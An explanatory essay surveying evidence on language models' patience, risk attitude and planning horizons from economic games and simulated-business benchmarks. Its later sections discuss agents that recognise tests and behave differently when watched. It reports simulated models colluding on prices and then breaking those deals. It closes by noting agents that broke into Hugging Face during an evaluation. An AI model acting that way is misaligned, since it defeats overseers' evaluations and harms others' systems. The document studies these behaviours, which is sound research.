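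Reframing had an even clearer effect on a simpler problem about sharing money. In Cook and colleagues' version of the dictator game, one player offers another part of a pot and keeps everything if the other refuses, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most models offered close to half. When the same payoffs were presented as a currency trader's decision about whether to offer a discount, offers moved towards zero. The model's role also mattered, as Mistral Small 3.1 recommended an offer of about 1% when advising the player but offered about 44% when told to act as the player. Identical payoffs therefore aren't enough to predict a choice, though the models may still have had a preference for fairness, since someone might share with a person but not with a financial institution.

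Cook and colleagues also tried to steer the models. Giving them detailed fictional identities strongly affected only Gemma 3 in the dictator game and had little effect on any model in the job search. Adding vectors to the activations changed Phi 4's estimated γ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but did not change Gemma 3's. A vector intended to change risk tolerance worked about as well as one intended to change patience, so the experiment couldn't show whether risk tolerance or patience determined the choice.

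Accepting a wage offer in the job search has consequences within the story, but it brings the model no income. As with a question about 20 cents, the model can't use the money offered. Nobody pays it, it usually has no account to hold the money, and it may not be running in four weeks' time. Hypothetical questions are weak evidence about people too, but people at least know what they would do with the money. Some models, notably Gemini and Qwen, often declined to choose or replied that they couldn't have such preferences.

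### Preferences or borrowed answers

One explanation of these results is that language models have weak preferences of their own, which wording easily overrides. Another is that they reproduce answers from their training text, which includes many studies of patience and risk, along with participants' answers.

Some models' explanations support the second view. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek how it had arrived at question 7, it described estimating what a typical person would choose and cited the economist David Laibson's work on discounting. It had answered 5 in another exchange, and defended both numbers as plausible human answers. Such explanations don't reliably show how a model produced an answer, because the model generates them as it generates any other text. Cook and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Many of the models they tested identified the job search as a well-known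 problem in economics, and reasoning traces in the dictator game referred to published research. Disguising that game seems to have worked partly by making models less likely to draw on this knowledge.

However, copying the average person can't explain all of the results. The models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were more patient than people. Qwen3-4B compared averages where most people show some aversion to risk, and it set selling prices below buying prices, the reverse of the usual gap. The patience and the reliance on averages might come from textbooks, which teach students to discount at modest rates and compare averages. Neither source explains the reversed prices. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to ask for too little when selling.

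Borrowed answers and confusion explain small models' choices about delay better than weak preferences do. Even a weak preference should make longer waits less attractive on average, but longer waits were no less attractive on average to most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested. Reasoning models do seem to consistently compare average payoffs when the odds are stated. This habit could affect what an agent acquires, whether or not we call it a preference.

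The distinction matters because a borrowed answer depends on the role the model is playing. A model that answers a questionnaire as a typical consumer might buy servers as a careful procurement officer. The γ estimated from the questionnaire would then be little help in predicting the purchase, even if the model played each role consistently.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) has models rate how they would feel about 40 possible wins and losses, and also choose between gambles. Agreement between the ratings and the choices would suggest a single underlying attitude but not establish it, because human writing connects feelings with choices, and a model that imitates it well should also show some agreement.

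A better test would offer a resource that the agent needs, in a situation where the two explanations predict different choices. Suppose an agent has a long programming job and a limited allowance of computing credits. It can have 20 extra credits now or 30 after the job ends, when it will have no use for them. The offer resembles a standard questionnaire item, so an agent imitating a patient respondent would often wait for the 30. An agent that wants credits for its job should take the 20, however patient it is. If the 30 credits would instead arrive halfway through the job, a patient agent should wait, provided it can manage without the 20 until then.

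An agent that chose correctly in both cases, under several unfamiliar descriptions, would be responding to what the credits could do rather than to the form of the question. Its choices would still reflect the job it had been given, so any γ inferred from them would describe the agent on that job. To learn whether the model is equally patient on other jobs, the operator would have to repeat the test with them.

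## What AI agents acquire in simulations and in use

Researchers have also given language models longer tasks in which money affects the outcome, such as running a simulated shop for a year. The agent can keep its money or spend it on stock or equipment, and its choice affects what it can do for the rest of the task. In many of these simulations, an agent that runs out of money has to stop, and that rule is enough to make the same agent cautious at one moment and reckless at another.

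### When running out ends the run

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse this effect with a "survival bandit". A bandit is a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, gains and losses change the agent's budget, and once the budget reaches zero the agent gets no more turns. The agent doesn't discount and is risk-neutral. It maximises its expected total over a fixed number of rounds, so it values each action at

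The formula adds the agent's expected reward now, with any loss capped at its current budget, to its expected reward from later rounds, counting only the cases in which it survives.

An agent with 10 left can't lose more than 10. Economists call this cap limited liability, and it encourages gambling. The later rounds encourage caution, because an agent that goes bust gets nothing from them.

One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. The user ends the conversation when the goodwill runs out.

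| Reply | Effect on goodwill | Average effect | Average effect with 10 left | Chance of ending the conversation with 10 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 10% |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 5% |

An assistant with plenty of goodwill gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average. With 10 left, it gives the very detailed answer if only one reply remains, because it can't lose more than 10. If a long conversation remains (somewhere between 100 and 200 replies in this example), it asks for more detail until it has built up a reserve. The reserve it needs before it can safely ignore the danger also shrinks as the end approaches.

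Because the assistant's goal stays the same throughout, caution can be evidence of a long horizon. If two assistants share this goal and each has 10 units of goodwill left, the one that asks for more detail probably expects the longer conversation. This inference requires knowing how much goodwill they have, since an assistant with enough of it gives the moderate answer whether it expects one more reply or 200. A fixed hazard rate, as in the server example, makes an agent value the future less. In the assistant's case, the agent can reduce the danger through its choices, and it will give up more to do so when it has more future to lose.

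The person who deployed the agent may not have the same protection. A trading agent that bankrupts a company stops collecting rewards, but the agent's owner may still owe the debts. A harsher penalty doesn't help. With 10 left and one reply to go, the assistant would still give the very detailed answer if it could lose 1,000 instead of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the owner can instead raise the rewards for a safe action's outcomes, but this is certain to work only if the risky action can't lead to the same outcomes.

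They also gave five language models a simpler game. The player starts with $1 and in each round can flip a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a golden coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. If losses stop at zero, the golden coin is the better first choice in a three-round game, with an average of about $6.88 against $6.50 for the silver coin. Over ten rounds the silver coin is better, at $11 against $10.

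All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold when the prompt encouraged them to take their time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. The reasoning models also chose silver when the prompt told them to answer quickly, so an instruction about effort changed their apparent attitude to risk.

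The researchers present these answers as illustrations, not statistics. The answers are also hard to interpret because the prompt doesn't say whether a player with $1 who loses $10 owes the other $9. If it does, silver is always the better choice, so the models that chose it may just have understood the game differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent, capping the last round's loss in its three-round calculation but counting the full $10 in its ten-round calculation. If it had counted the full loss both times, it would have chosen silver both times, so its switch from gold to silver is poor evidence that it was responding to the number of rounds.

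### What agents do with a business's money

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash left at the end, and bankruptcy ends the run. Advertising and product development cost money immediately but bring in revenue weeks later, so the agent has to choose between keeping cash and investing it.

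In Claude Fable 5's best run, investment reduced its cash to about $626,000 by day 30, and it finished with $12.6 million. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly decided to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and its best run finished with about $71,000. Dwindling reserves could explain this caution without any difference in patience, since the survival bandit model predicts that any agent with dwindling reserves and many days to go will protect its cash. Forecasting skill also matters, because an agent that can't foresee a return has little reason to invest. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their own cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weaker models did.

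Bankruptcies are also a poor measure of risk attitude. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, which looks like gambling. Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even in its best run it ended with only about $44,000 of the original million. Three runs per model are too few to distinguish willingness to take risks from bad management. *RetailBench* (2026), which simulates a shop for up to 180 days, makes this harder by selecting each model's longest-surviving run, so a model that gambled and lost in its other runs could appear safe.

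A simple program outperformed every model in CEO-Bench, finishing with $15.8 million. It was the best of 24 versions that the researchers tried. It spends $6,000 a day on development for one group of customers, adds $750 a day of advertising from day 20, and stops both if cash falls to $100,000. The program never considers the future, so accounts that suggest a patient investor with a prudent reserve can come from a rule that involves no discounting and no attitude to risk.

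The purchases most like the server are in *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Its agents run an outdoor-equipment rental shop for 200 days and buy tents, chairs and sleeping gear that they can rent out many times. Because equipment spending is capped, they may have to sell one item to buy another. Only GPT 6.1 Sol beat a fixed set of rules in both simulated worlds.

Another model, GPT 6 Luna, owned comfortable chairs that cost about 103 yuan each and considered replacing them with a model at about 36 yuan. It calculated the payback time and identified something it could sell to fund the purchase. Two weeks later it decided to keep its existing chairs, and it didn't return to that plan. It bought the cheaper chairs more than two months after first assessing them. Luna may have lost track of its own analysis, because each simulated day begins with a new session and the agent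 has to rely on business records and notes. The delay could also reflect impatience or caution.

Luna also held a sleeping pad back from walk-in customers for twelve days before a customer was due to collect it. It could have rented the pad out at a profit and had it back a week before it was needed. Huang and colleagues found missed opportunities of this kind on an average of 31% of sampled days for Luna and 12.5% for Sol. The researchers projected that the rentals Luna turned down wouldn't have endangered its bookings, so miscalculation explains its apparent greater caution at least as well as risk aversion does.

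Other simulations also suggest that poor planning can look like impatience. In the bargaining game of *SidConArena* (2026), agents conserve resources early and fail to buy productive assets that would have benefited them later. The paper attributes this to weak reasoning about delayed returns. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which agents can train or bid for work immediately, and an agent that reasons only one period ahead bids too often. Someone who fitted a discount factor to either record would estimate a low γ, even if the agent fully valued later rewards but failed to work out how to get them.

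Waiting can be equally misleading evidence of an agent's time horizon or risk attitude. In *StoreBench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash tried nine times to run an online store for a simulated year. In four attempts, it claimed that a background process was running the store and waited instead of acting. Those attempts scored about 0.1 on average, compared with 0.8 for the other five. In those four, the agent spent little and held on through the year because it misunderstood what was happening.

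Competitors make an agent's time horizon even harder to infer. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Giving up a lasting agreement for immediate sales may have been shortsighted, but a patient agent would do the same if it expected its rivals to cheat first.

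### End dates and durable assets

How much stock an agent should hold on the last day depends on how the task values unsold goods. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs one vending machine, counts them at their wholesale price. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the successor counts only money at the end of a simulated year. An agent that buys $100 of drinks on the final evening therefore loses nothing under the first rule and $100 under the second. The purchase is a mistake only in the second benchmark, even though the agent could be equally patient in both.

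*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts unexpired stock at cost, after an agent has run 20 vending machines for 180 days. In OutfitterBench, unused equipment keeps at most 55% of its purchase price. A purchase implies a shorter time horizon if the agent can resell what it buys. An agent that doesn't discount needs nine periods of use to justify a server that costs 100 and saves 12 a period. If it could always resell the server for 55, it would need only four.

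A few studies change the length of the task. Chen and colleagues cut their simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise cash over the shorter period. No model finished above its starting balance. The paper reports the agents' cash but not whether they gave up investments that would no longer pay off in time. StoreBench includes both short tasks and a year-long one, but these also differ in the software that runs the agent and in how much the models reason, so the effect of length alone is unclear.

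The best evidence that agents respond to an end date comes from *Theory of Scene* (2026). In its game, several agents harvest a shared resource, such as a fishery, that grows back only if they leave enough of it. The researchers lengthened the game from 12 rounds to 120, with a known end. Agents using the paper's coordination method took about half of the fish in each ordinary round and kept the stock full. At the end, when the remaining fish had no further use, they took nearly all of them.

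These agents preserved the resource while it still had future use, then used it up once it didn't, with no change in their goal. Agents using two rival methods lost the fishery much earlier, which may reflect a failure to coordinate rather than impatience. The agents were harvesting a resource they already shared, so the game doesn't show whether they would pay for a durable asset.

Durability has received even less attention. In AutoVend, some stock expires after 30 days and some after 90, and OutfitterBench's products wear out at different rates. In both, the products also differ in other ways that affect demand, so comparing purchases of long-lived and short-lived products wouldn't isolate the effect of lifespan. None of these studies varies only how long an asset lasts, or reports how purchases of durable assets change when only the end date changes.

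No one has yet run the part of the four-part test that varies the end date in a simulated business. Researchers could do this with OutfitterBench as it is, because it can reproduce the same random events from run to run. They could restart a shop on day 100, tell the agent that it has either 20 or 100 days left, and compare its equipment orders. An agent that ordered the same equipment in both cases would be ignoring the end date, even if it performed well.

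### Whose horizon and whose caution

Even an agent that responded perfectly to the end date would reveal only the time horizon of its task. CEO-Bench scores cash on day 500, so a competent agent plans up to day 500 and no further. It should let product quality decline near the end, because quality earns nothing after the simulation stops. This behavior is little evidence of how far ahead the same model would plan if it were managing a pension fund.

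Instructions can determine caution in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. In the instructions quoted in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic told the model to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes a further passage in which Anthropic told the model that the shop could store about 30 of each product and that orders shouldn't greatly exceed this. If the agent kept cash in reserve and bought small batches, it was following its instructions. Large orders would have been more informative because they would have gone against them.

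An agent's attitude to risk may also come from its user. Developers can build an agent as a proxy that copies the user's attitude, so that the same model would gamble for one investor and hold cash for another. They can also build it as a tool with fixed limits on risk, in which case its caution reflects what the developers thought acceptable. Running the agent for several users would help to distinguish the two. If its purchases become riskier when the user is bolder, it is probably acting as a proxy. If they stay the same, the cause could be preset limits or the model's training, and the operator would have to relax the limits to find out which.

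Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that an agent may also plan less far ahead than its user would like, either because its designers set a shorter horizon or because planning further takes too much computation. Suppose a user wants a conversation of 200 replies, but the assistant plans only one reply ahead. With 10 units of goodwill left, the assistant will risk the very detailed answer when the user would rather it asked for more detail. A longer planning horizon would remove this recklessness without any change in the assistant's attitude to risk.

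The software around a model also affects its behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their own minimal program and in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The agents took far fewer actions per simulated day and ended with less money in the commercial tools. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused this. Their own program also erases the agent's history at the start of every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and an editable memory file. An agent that doesn't record why it started a research project may abandon the project a week later and seem impatient.

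If a tendency persists across users, tasks and software, the remaining explanation is a stable disposition from training. These benchmarks can't establish such a disposition because each holds most of those conditions fixed.

### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that suspects it is in a simulation has reasons to behave differently, even if its patience and attitude to risk stay the same. If it thinks only the final balance counts, it may neglect customers who would matter to a real shop after the simulation's last day. If it thinks someone is checking for reckless behaviour, it may hold more cash than usual, or archive old records it would otherwise delete.

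This can greatly weaken the evidence from a purchase. In an earlier example, a farsighted agent would buy the server with probability 0.8 and a shortsighted one with probability 0.1, a ratio of 8. Suppose half of shortsighted agents recognise the test, guess that the examiner wants to see long-term planning, and buy with probability 0.8. The probability that a shortsighted agent buys then rises to 0.45, and the ratio falls to about 1.8.

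Recognising the dictator game may have affected the models that Cook and colleagues studied, which offered less once the researchers disguised the game. A model can recognise a famous experiment without being aware that someone is testing it, but either recognition or awareness may make its choice depend on the answer it thinks is expected.

Designers can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, but they can't rule out recognition. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench, recommends making the environment realistic and creating incentives without forcing the model into a particular behaviour. Shops with real customers and money avoid part of the problem, but their operators can't rerun the same month with a different end date.

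An agent's motives can also be unclear when its actions have real consequences. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. What the agents took did not by itself show why they took it.
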